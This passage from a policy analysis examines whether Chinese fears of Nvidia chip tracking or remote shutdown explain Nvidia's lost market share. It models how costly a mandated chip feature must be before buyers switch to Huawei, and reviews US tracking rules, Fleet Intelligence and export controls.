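The rule for state-funded data centres is better evidence. It excluded all foreign AI chips, including those from AMD, which the CAC had not accused of anything in its July statement. Beijing has also drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware. A quota based on where chips come from fits a policy of self-reliance better than a policy aimed at a dangerous function.

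A security motive could explain why officials advised most strongly against using the H20 for government and national security work, where remote tracking or shutdown could do the most harm. But a government promoting domestic suppliers might also start with its own agencies and state-owned companies, since it controls their budgets.

Self-reliance has a security motive separate from tracking. Xu concedes that Huawei's chips are less powerful than imported ones but says their supply is guaranteed. ServerNews reports that he also said people in China don't accept a future in which outsiders decide whether they can have certain products. Xu would benefit if customers feared Nvidia's chips, because he sells competing ones, but in this account he talks about supply and never mentions backdoors.

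The fear of losing access to American chips overlaps with the fear of remote shutdown. An export ban stops future purchases, while remote disabling could stop chips a company has already installed. Officials who had watched Washington cut off H20 sales in April 2025 might reasonably have taken the second possibility more seriously. In that case, fear of shutdown would have added to a policy that had already grown out of the US denying China chips.

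Bargaining fits the sequence less well. Washington agreed to allow H20 sales in July 2025 and H200 sales that December, and each time Beijing obstructed them. It may have been holding out for something better, such as the high-bandwidth memory it had requested in trade talks. The first H200s entered the mainland in August 2026, a few weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. But about 600,000 were still waiting in Hong Kong in November, so any concession was small.

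Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips one day before Huawei announced its long-term chip plans in September 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). A year later, Huawei presented new systems a week before the planned Trump–Xi meeting, according to AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). Neither date is good evidence of coordination, because Huawei makes such announcements at a conference every September.

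### What Chinese companies wanted

An official responsible for national security might reject a chip because of a small risk that a foreign government could disable it in a crisis. A company trying to train a model this year may accept the same risk because it would otherwise have to train a worse model or wait. Companies also have to obey officials, so their legal purchases reflect what they could get permission to buy as well as what they wanted.

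The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China suggests that fear of tracking did not turn buyers away. A company that buys a smuggled chip ignores American rules and perhaps Chinese customs rules, pays more, and may not be able to get the chip repaired. Few buyers would accept this if they feared tracking enough to avoid Nvidia.

Chinese companies smuggled about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into the country in three months of 2025, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The most sought after was the B200, a Blackwell chip that Washington bans from China. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", and $1 billion a quarter is only about 1% of its current data-centre revenue. But it is a much larger amount relative to sales by Chinese suppliers, which Morgan Stanley expects to sell about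 $21 billion of AI chips this year, or a little over $5 billion a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware.

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 32 of Nvidia's banned B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. This would be surprising, because state-owned companies face the strongest pressure to buy domestic chips. But Lava couldn't tell where the chips physically were, and they could belong to China Telecom's customers. They would also fill only four ordinary eight-chip servers. The finding adds to the evidence that banned chips reach Chinese users, but it doesn't show that a state-owned company chose to buy them.

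Huang confirmed the smuggling on December 3, 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The admission is credible because it damages Nvidia, which was already facing questions about whether it had done enough to keep its chips out of China.

Huang told senators much less about who was responsible. He said Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, had smuggled chips to China, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, and the Justice Department is also investigating. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips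 to a customer it thought was diverting them, and added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

The prices that Chinese companies openly pay suggest the same preference. By October 2026, H200 server prices on the mainland had tripled to about $111,000 per chip. Scarcity can raise prices, so this increase doesn't show that Chinese buyers had no security concerns. Still, a buyer who seriously expected someone to disable the server would be unlikely to pay so much for it.

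Blackwell chips are a harder test because Nvidia chose them for its first location-checking software, which should have made buyers more suspicious of them. Yet by autumn 2026 a Blackwell server cost about three times as much in China as an H200 server. The software was optional, which may have reassured buyers, and anyone buying from a smuggler would have every reason not to install it.

Some Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia chips abroad. At the December hearing, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, cited reports that they were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The operator of a rented chip can see which customer is using it and cut them off without any special hardware. Developers who rent chips this way face a more obvious risk of monitoring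 and shutdown than they would with an H20 in their own building.

All of this evidence comes from companies that still wanted Nvidia chips. It shows that plenty of demand survived, including demand for chips much more capable than the H20. But it can't show how many buyers the accusation put off, because a bank or ministry that had privately decided the chips were unsafe wouldn't appear in smuggling cases or resale prices.

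### A sincere fear or a pretext?

The CAC says publicly that the security risk was real, and people close to the agency told Chen, the newsletter writer, that officials feared a future remote shutdown. The best case for believing them holds even if the H20 has no hidden switch. American lawmakers were proposing mandatory tracking, Nvidia controls the signing keys for its chips' firmware, and Washington had just changed its policy on the H20 twice in four months. Officials could reasonably want to avoid relying on such chips before any American law required tracking.

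Later events have made that worry more reasonable. Huang told senators in a written statement that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. A Chinese regulator could now cite Nvidia's chief executive to argue that the company wants to know where its chips go. The statement can't have influenced the events of 2025, though, and helping to detect smuggling is different from being able to switch off a customer's chip.

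Chen comes closest to the opposing view, reading the summons as a political signal mostly for a Chinese audience, although he didn't claim that officials had invented their fears. The security concern may have been a pretext, since the CAC published no evidence and other agencies went on to restrict foreign chips that nobody had accused of tracking. A security claim would also have helped any officials who wanted to discourage purchases, because a company that ignored it would seem disloyal as well as wasteful.

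Beijing's handling of the H200 supports the pretext theory more strongly than anything in the summons. In July 2026 officials told leading Chinese AI developers that they might get limited numbers of H200s for training. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20, and training advanced models is among its most valuable uses for a Chinese company. If officials believed that the United States could covertly track or disable Hopper chips, they were willing to accept that risk for training, where domestic chips were weakest.

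That pattern is hard to explain by fear of tracking alone, but officials may still have had a modest, sincere fear. They may have accepted the risk for a limited number of commercial chips but not for government systems. In that case, self-reliance would explain most of the policy, and the tracking dispute would have given officials another reason to act and a convenient first target.

### How much of the shift tracking could explain

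The dates limit how much of Nvidia's decline fear of tracking could explain. Nvidia's share fell from 95% to 34% or 8%, depending on whether one uses IDC's or Bernstein's figure for 2026, a loss of 61 or 87 points. Since 29 of those points had gone by 2024, at most about half to two-thirds of the decline could have followed the accusation. Fear of tracking explains far less than that, because the later period also includes the American ban on the H20 and Beijing's general rule against foreign chips.

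H20 sales give a more useful estimate of the accusation's effect. For a few weeks after mid-July 2025, Washington was willing to allow sales and Beijing had not yet imposed its broader restrictions, so the accusation was most likely to affect sales on its own then. Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s for the Chinese market, but large orders from its customers never came. According to Tom's Hardware, buyers in China bought about 4 million AI chips in 2025, and 2.2 million of them (55%) were Nvidia's.

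- If Nvidia had sold the 300,000 H20s in addition to everything else, its share would have been 2.5 / 4.3, or about 58%.
- If each H20 had replaced a competitor's chip, its share would have been 2.5 / 4, or about 63%.

Losing those sales therefore lowered Nvidia's market share by roughly 3 to 8 points in 2025, a small part of its total loss of 61 to 87 points. Fear of tracking may not explain all of those 3 to 8 points, since some customers might have rejected the H20 because it was weak or simply because officials disapproved of it.

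The estimate would be too low if the same fear was also an important reason for the data-centre rule or the delays to H200 imports. Officials haven't published their reasons for either, so this remains possible. But a rule that excludes every foreign AI chip would have reduced Nvidia's sales even if nothing in its chips could be used to track them.

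## How costly must a required feature be before a buyer changes supplier?

A buyer may dislike a required feature and still buy the chip that has it, because the alternative is worse. How bad the feature has to be depends on how the two chips compare without it and how hard it is to move software between them. A simple model, made up for illustration, combines these. The buyer stays with the bound supplier as long as

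(1 − *c*) × *x*_B ≥ (1 − *s*) × *x*_U.

- *x*_B and *x*_U are the performance per dollar of the bound and unbound suppliers' chips.
- *c* is the share of the bound chip's value that the buyer loses because of the feature.
- *s* is the share of the unbound chip's value that the buyer loses by moving software to it.

Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even cost:

*c*∗ = 1 − (1 − *s*) × *x*_U / *x*_B.

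A buyer won't change supplier over a feature that costs it less than *c*∗. If *c*∗ is negative, the unbound chip was already the better buy, even without the feature.

### Nvidia's B300 against Huawei's 950DT

Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so one B300 costs about as much as two 950DTs. The B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second (13.5 PFLOPS), compared with 4 PFLOPS for the two Huawei chips combined. The two Huawei chips together have the same memory bandwidth as the B300, 8 TB/s.

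The break-even cost therefore depends on what the buyer wants to do. For work limited by arithmetic, *x*_U / *x*_B is 4 / 13.5, or about 0.30. Even if moving the software cost nothing, the feature would have to reduce the B300's value by about 70% before the buyer changed supplier. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the ratio is 1, so *c*∗ equals *s*, and the trouble of moving software is the buyer's only reason to stay.

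Training and prefill are closer to the first case, and decode is closer to the second. Most buyers do some of each. Suppose a job takes a B300 one hour, half of it limited by arithmetic and half by bandwidth. The two 950DTs would need about 1.7 hours for the first half and the same half-hour for the second, or 2.2 hours in all. That makes *c*∗ about 54% if *s* is zero. The B300's lead is smaller on the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers that developers normally use for training, so 70% is a high estimate for training.

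Huawei's price has since risen. In September, Reuters reported a price of 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT, nearly double Epoch AI's assumption. At that price, *c*∗ rises to 84% for arithmetic and 46% for bandwidth, again with *s* at zero.

Almost nobody gets to make this particular choice. Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300, and buyers elsewhere can hardly get a 950DT.

### The H20 against the 910C

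Chinese companies had a real choice between the H20 and Huawei's chips. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, or roughly 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. According to TrendForce, Huawei's 910C has 800 trillion operations per second and 3.2 TB/s.

Prices are less certain, partly because the figures for the H20 and the 910C come from different years. Distributors sold the H20 for about 100,000 yuan around its launch, according to Techzine, which warns that hardly anyone buys a single card. Reuters reports that a 910C board cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 110,000 by September.

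The table shows the break-even cost for each pair, first with free software migration and then with a loss of 25%.

| Chips and prices | Work limited by | *x*_U / *x*_B | Break-even, *s* = 0 | Break-even, *s* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 and 950DT at $20,000 | arithmetic | 0.30 | 70% | 78% |
| B300 and 950DT at $20,000 | bandwidth | 1.00 | 0% | 25% |
| B300 and 950DT at $37,000 | arithmetic | 0.16 | 84% | 88% |
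| B300 and 950DT at $37,000 | bandwidth | 0.54 | 46% | 60% |
| H20 and 910C at 90,000 yuan | arithmetic | 6.0 | negative | negative |
| H20 and 910C at 90,000 yuan | bandwidth | 0.89 | 11% | 33% |
| H20 and 910C at 110,000 yuan | arithmetic | 4.9 | negative | negative |
| H20 and 910C at 110,000 yuan | bandwidth | 0.73 | 27% | 45% |

A company that cared only about arithmetic performance would have chosen the H20 over Huawei's 910C only if switching to Huawei wasted more than about 80% of the 910C's performance. Yet Nvidia once dominated the Chinese market largely through H20 sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Those buyers must have been paying for memory bandwidth and familiar software, so the bandwidth rows probably describe them better.

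These margins are thin compared with the B300's. American rules had already removed most of the reasons to stay with Nvidia, so a feature that would make few B300 buyers switch might have made some H20 buyers switch. Denial controls can therefore make a later feature mandate harder to sustain if they leave bound suppliers with only weak products to sell.

Including electricity changes the comparison only a little. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei's 384-chip system uses 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip rack for the same amount of computing. If electricity were a buyer's only cost, *c*∗ for arithmetic would be about 62%, a little below the 70% calculated from chip prices. Counting both costs would give a figure between the two. Patel et al. add that China has plenty of power.

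### What moving the software costs

Public figures allow two rough estimates of *s*. The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is 81% of the H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers got only 60% of the H100's performance when running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. That is about a quarter less than the rated speed suggests, though some of the loss may come from the hardware.

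The other estimate comes from what Chinese buyers pay. By October 2026 an H200 bought as part of a server cost about $111,000 in mainland China, three times the quoted price of Huawei's 950DT. A dollar spent on the H200 bought only about two-thirds as much 8-bit arithmetic as a dollar spent on the 950DT. Buyers who still chose the H200 were acting as if switching to Huawei would waste at least a third of the 950DT's value. That estimate is probably too high, because the H200 price includes the rest of the server and many of these buyers couldn't have got a 950DT at all.

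Both figures leave out the one-time work of rewriting and testing programs, which weighs much more on small buyers. If that work cost $20 million, it would equal more than half the purchase price for a company buying 1,000 of the 950DT for $37 million. Eric Xu of Huawei says China's leading labs now need clusters of about 200,000 chips, according to the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 (*华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货*, 2026). The same $20 million would be about 0.3% of the cost of a cluster that size. Software therefore does least to hold back the labs that most concern a government worried about very large training runs.

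Huawei and DeepSeek are also working to bring *s* down. DeepSeek has released tools that let programmers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design unit, says that new compiler languages are closing the gap with CUDA and that leading labs care less about CUDA than they did two years ago, though he has an interest in customers believing this. The developer community still seems small, since Huawei counts 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, as reported by AsiaOne.

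### What a feature costs the buyer

The cost of a feature has several parts:

*c* = *r* + *p* + *h* + *q* × *L*.

Here *r* is the running cost, such as a slower or more expensive chip, and *p* is what the buyer would pay to avoid revealing the information the feature collects. *h* is the expected damage from attackers who exploit the feature. The last term is the chance *q* that someone shuts the chip down, times the loss *L* this would cause. All the costs are shares of the chip's value.

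The loss from a shutdown, *L*, varies more between buyers than anything else in the model. A chip that stops halfway through its working life has lost about half its value, so *L* is 0.5 for a buyer who can easily move the work elsewhere. For a bank or a ministry that can't, the damage might be ten times the value of the chip. With a break-even cost of 33%, as for the H20 in the table, and no other costs, the first buyer would accept a shutdown risk of up to 66%, and the second would change supplier at just over 3%. The same rule could therefore drive away most of Nvidia's government customers in a country while commercial buyers there hardly reacted.

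Only the risk that the mandate adds counts towards *q*, because a buyer who keeps installing Nvidia's firmware updates already accepts some risk of shutdown.

### Which features cost most

**Location verification** is the cheapest of the three main proposals for the buyer. The chip only needs to sign a short reply occasionally, which takes almost no computing time. Ansari reports an estimate that the network of servers would cost less than $1 million. If all 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 used it, that would be under 20 cents per chip.

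The loss of privacy can also be small. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a remote check might reveal only a chip's general location. Sending inspectors to count chips and install security cameras, the alternative they consider, would expose much more.

Scher and Thiergart see the chip's private key as the main weakness. An owner who extracts the key from their own chip cheats the regulator and loses nothing. Theft by an outsider matters more if the same key also proves to cloud customers that nobody has tampered with the chip. Chips will probably need better protection against tampering, which would raise *r*.

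**Usage metering** costs more, but how much more depends on the design. Ansari describes three:

- **Existing counters.** Reusing the H100's counters would add almost nothing to the cost, but this design would be the easiest to cheat.
- **Many small security blocks.** One proposal spreads 10,000 blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. That makes at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.
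- **A guarantee processor.** A second processor in a tamper-proof case monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down, and if the second processor fails, the whole chip may stop working.

The third design is the most intrusive. According to Scher and Thiergart, its processor might save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it can connect to. A snapshot could contain a company's unreleased model, so the buyer would want strong guarantees about who could read it. Some versions have a case that destroys the chip if it detects tampering, so a false alarm would destroy a working chip.

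**Remote disable** costs no more in hardware than metering. The same 10,000 small blocks, which take up 0.5% of the silicon, can also check for a valid licence and switch off essential circuits if there isn't one. The extra cost to the buyer comes almost entirely from *h*, because of the single point of failure that Nvidia's David Reber warned about, and from *q* × *L*. The risk of shutdown includes accidents, such as a licence server that fails or a renewal delayed by a trade dispute.

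| Feature | Running cost | Privacy | New security holes | Risk of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | very low | general location | stolen keys | none from the check itself |
| Usage metering | very low to unknown | amount of computing, perhaps memory contents | depends on the design | none from counting alone |
| Remote disable | low | little need to reveal anything | attackers could stop many chips | highest |

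The ranking is a judgement based on published designs, since no one has measured how much buyers would pay to avoid each feature. It also depends on what happens when a chip breaks the rules. Ansari describes another proposal in which a chip halts automatically after a set number of operations. A location check could work the same way if the chip stopped after missing a reply. Either feature would then have much of the same effect on buyers as remote disable, whatever its legal name.

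One less discussed feature could have a very different *c* for two buyers of the same chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass in or out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. A company that only runs finished models would lose almost none of the chips' value, while one that bought them for a large training run would lose nearly all of it. The B300's 84% margin wouldn't be enough to keep the second company as a customer.

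Suppliers bound by a mandate can respond by cutting prices. To offset a feature that costs buyers 10%, Nvidia would have to cut its price by 10%, or $4,000 for a B300. It has cut prices to compete with Huawei before. When the H20 was new, plentiful supply pushed its price below that of Huawei's 910B, according to KrASIA's *Nvidia's AI chip faces weak demand and fierce competition in China*.

### When governments make the choice

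The model assumes that the buyer can choose either chip. For Chinese buyers, U.S. or Chinese officials have often made that choice instead, as Washington did with the B300 and Beijing with most H200s. A ban is equivalent to setting *x*_B to zero, so the buyer changes supplier even if the chip has no new feature.

虎嗅网 reports that Nvidia told investors in August it was struggling to offer a competitive data-centre product that both governments would approve. Removing a tracking feature would ease at most one government's objections. According to Tom's Hardware, Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply about 86% of China's AI chips by 2030. Bans and quotas could bring that about even if Nvidia's chips remained much better value.

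### When Huawei has nothing to sell

A buyer that wants to change supplier may also find that no other supplier has chips to spare. Xu says Huawei sells every AI chip it makes and has told its suppliers to speed up production. He expects the worldwide shortage to last until about 2029, and perhaps longer in China. Another Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, admits that China's advanced factories can't make enough chips for both phones and AI.

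By late August the 910C had sold out in China, and Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace the H200 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Foreign buyers have even less chance of getting a 910C. In June, Huawei was considering Latin America as a market for Ascend chips (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*), but by September it had put its global plans on hold because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei now sends only small amounts abroad.

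The model captures some of this shortage as a higher price. Reuters found that the price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 in 2026, which cut its performance per dollar by at least a quarter. Each increase lowers *x*_U and gives bound suppliers more room to add features. If a mandate sent new customers to Huawei, they would push the price up further and make switching less attractive for the next buyer.

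But a chip's price doesn't indicate whether buyers can get it. If the buyers of 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output tried to switch to Huawei, they would need every chip Huawei makes, and all of those already have customers. So in the short run, a mandate would mostly change who gets Huawei's chips and would barely increase the total computing power outside the rules.

The effect could be larger over several years, because more orders at higher prices would give Huawei money to expand and CXMT a stronger commercial reason to make high-bandwidth memory. The output they could add would still depend on foreign tools and manufacturing yields.

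### When buyers move early

In the model, each purchase is also a separate decision, but companies plan years ahead. In March 2025 the large Chinese server maker H3C warned customers that the H20's supply chain faced "significant uncertainties" and that its stock was nearly gone, according to Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*. The warning gave customers a good reason to try another supplier four months before the dispute over tracking, when no government had required any feature in the H20.

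A buyer gives up fairly little by trying a Chinese supplier. If a company spends 10% of its budget on Huawei's 950DT and the rest on Nvidia's B300, it gets about 7–8% less arithmetic throughput than if it had bought only the B300, before any software losses. In return, its engineers learn to use the alternative. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese customers now make continued supply a condition of buying, because a single export licence doesn't give them enough confidence to plan several years of expansion.

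Once the company has moved its programs, most of *s* is gone. At Epoch AI's prices, the break-even cost for bandwidth-limited work would then fall close to zero. If Huawei had chips to sell, even a cheap feature such as location verification could lead the company to buy its next chips from Huawei.

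## Will tracking rules push buyers in other countries towards Chinese chips?

There is little sign so far that tracking rules are pushing buyers outside China towards Huawei. Huawei has looked for customers in Malaysia, Egypt, South Korea and Latin America, but these efforts all became public before Nvidia made tracking compulsory for any buyer. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

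The rules are new. One took effect in November, Nvidia announced another as company policy on November 30, and a third is still in Congress.

Beijing can't order third-country buyers (those outside both China and the allied countries that supply chips) to buy Chinese chips, so their choices are a better test of how tracking affects sales than Chinese companies' choices are.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

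The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the US Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to let officials check whether anyone had diverted a chip to China or another forbidden destination.

A seller might be able to comply without changing the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections of the buyer's site, attestations by companies about where their chips are, and location signals. Location signals are the strictest option because the chip would have to report its location whenever it came online.

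*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical ones such as periodic audits. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and one would be enough.

The department's choice between audits and location signals matters a great deal for sales. An audit takes some of the buyer's staff time and requires letting outsiders into the building, but it adds nothing to the chip that an attacker could exploit. It would therefore give a buyer who feared hidden functions no new reason to prefer Huawei. If the department chose location signals, the same buyer might hesitate.

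Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections could be predictable, which would let a smuggler move evidence before the auditors arrived. Random visits would fix that, as they do in nuclear inspections, but they would be more of a nuisance for honest buyers.

The March text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. This protects companies from impossible demands but could exclude better methods developed later.

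Supporters want to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the Asian provisions of the two versions. After those votes, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures, the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts.

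Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, and Faisal reports that he gave it on December 3. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported slightly more cautiously that Scott had signalled his support for the first time.

As of early December, the Act was therefore close to passing. If it passes this month with the one-year deadline intact, the Commerce Department will have until about December 2027 to act, and many buyers may not face the requirement until then.

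### Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds

On November 30, 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

The software was optional when Nvidia launched it in December 2025, and the company stressed that it contained no kill switch, Wccftech reported. Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). By early November, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to sign up for it to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

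Fleet Intelligence uses the server's telemetry and communication delays to judge whether a chip is in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also uses the chips' signed attestation reports. BIS, the US export-control agency, uses the resulting records in its audits (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). A customer who runs the software therefore gives information to Nvidia and, during an audit, to the US government.

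Location checks based on signal timing are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even small delays in network equipment make the result less precise.

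Twenty miles is still precise enough for the main purpose. Malaysia is more than 1,000 kilometres from mainland China, so a working check could easily detect that a server had moved from one to the other, but it couldn't reliably distinguish between two neighbouring data centres.

Voltgrid News also reports a warning that an owner with enough resources could make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. A timing check would be hard to defeat, since someone in China would need the chip's extracted key and a computer near the permitted site that could use the key to answer the check. Faking the telemetry might be easier, since the server belongs to the owner.

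Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, probably well under 2% of the Nvidia chips in use. Nvidia hasn't published that total, but Epoch AI expects it to make 5.9 million chips in 2026 alone. Attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

Nvidia hasn't said when neoclouds must comply, which chips the requirement covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. Until it does, nobody can say how strict the requirement is, and a neocloud has little reason to change supplier over it.

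### The remote-access rule

A location check can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia, the server stays where it is supposed to be and passes the check. Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

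The US rule in force since November 19 covers such rentals. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The licence requirement applies to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, their foreign subsidiaries, or customers from other countries under a US arms embargo.

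The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with American headquarters. Morrison Foerster notes that in that case the exporter only has to report the transaction. A qualifying American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips without the licence that a Malaysian rival would need.

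This is a denial control. It gives third-country buyers a much stronger reason to look for other suppliers than a location check does, because a refused licence makes an Nvidia chip unavailable, while tracking makes it only slightly less attractive.

Some buyers may already be unable to get Nvidia servers. In late November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to hold back servers bound for the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule (Tanner, *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*). The report relied on three unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

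China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures on November 17, after the US published the rule and before it took effect. The ministry said the new limits went against agreements between the two countries' leaders and endangered the global chip supply, and it asked for talks. A trade truce between the two countries is due to end in January, so the ministry may also have been preparing for the next negotiation.

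The rule could raise or lower Huawei's exports. Malaysian or Brazilian companies that can't get licences may ask Huawei for chips. But Chinese companies that lose access to the Nvidia servers they rent abroad will want more Ascend chips at home, where Huawei already can't meet demand. In the short run, this extra Chinese demand could well be the larger effect, leaving fewer chips for foreign customers.

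### The argument over lost sales

The commercial case against tracking is that foreign buyers who distrust a tracked chip will choose an untracked one. American companies would lose revenue, and the rules would cover a smaller share of the world's computing power. This argument holds only if buyers dislike tracking enough to accept a worse chip and another supplier has untracked chips to sell.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act partly on technical grounds, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association has a clear interest in resisting the mandates, because its members would pay for any new tracking mechanism and bear any loss of sales.

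Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He says its representatives said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account, which Newsroom America summarises. Foster wants the Act to pass and is the only public source for these discussions.

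Nvidia's later decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds in dozens of countries supports Foster on feasibility, since the company would hardly have done so if it thought location checks didn't work. The association's description of the checks as "untested" has held up better, because monitoring 100,000 chips for cooperative customers is much easier than monitoring millions, some of them held by smugglers. The March text already addresses the worry about infeasible demands by ruling them out.

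Nvidia also had political reasons to change course. It announced the requirement days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress about its chips reaching China. It may have expected tracking to reduce sales and accepted some loss to avoid harsher rules. But if it had expected many customers to leave, it would probably have waited for Congress to require tracking.

Supporters of tracking reply that verification could increase sales, because officials should be quicker to approve exports they can check. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, sells Nvidia systems. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive there, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped customers get approval.

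Rudometkin was worried about the licensing. He said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He sells these systems for a living, so he has reason to accept a free piece of software that gets them through customs and to complain about a rule that delays them. But a reseller would also be among the first to hear if buyers were refusing tracked chips, and he didn't mention any refusals.

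The promised benefit depends on BIS, which hasn't said that customers who run Fleet Intelligence will get licences faster. If licensing doesn't speed up, these customers will have accepted tracking without getting that benefit.

Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and let the chip connect only after the licence was verified. That would bring back the risk of a remote shutdown. In the earlier break-even model, even a small chance of a shutdown could drive away a bank or ministry. Evidence that buyers tolerate location checks wouldn't show that they would tolerate this licence requirement.

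### Where Huawei has tried to sell abroad

Malaysia is the best-documented case. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data (Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). The same article says the choice would be a major victory for Chinese AI technology. Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C for the project, which the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages (Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*).

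*Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Malaysian government had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear. At the September price of about 110,000 yuan ($16,300) for a 910C board, the $494 million budget would buy at most roughly 30,000 chips, assuming the government spent nothing on buildings, networks or staff. They would be equivalent to about 24,000 H100s, or 0.1% of what Nvidia is expected to make this year.

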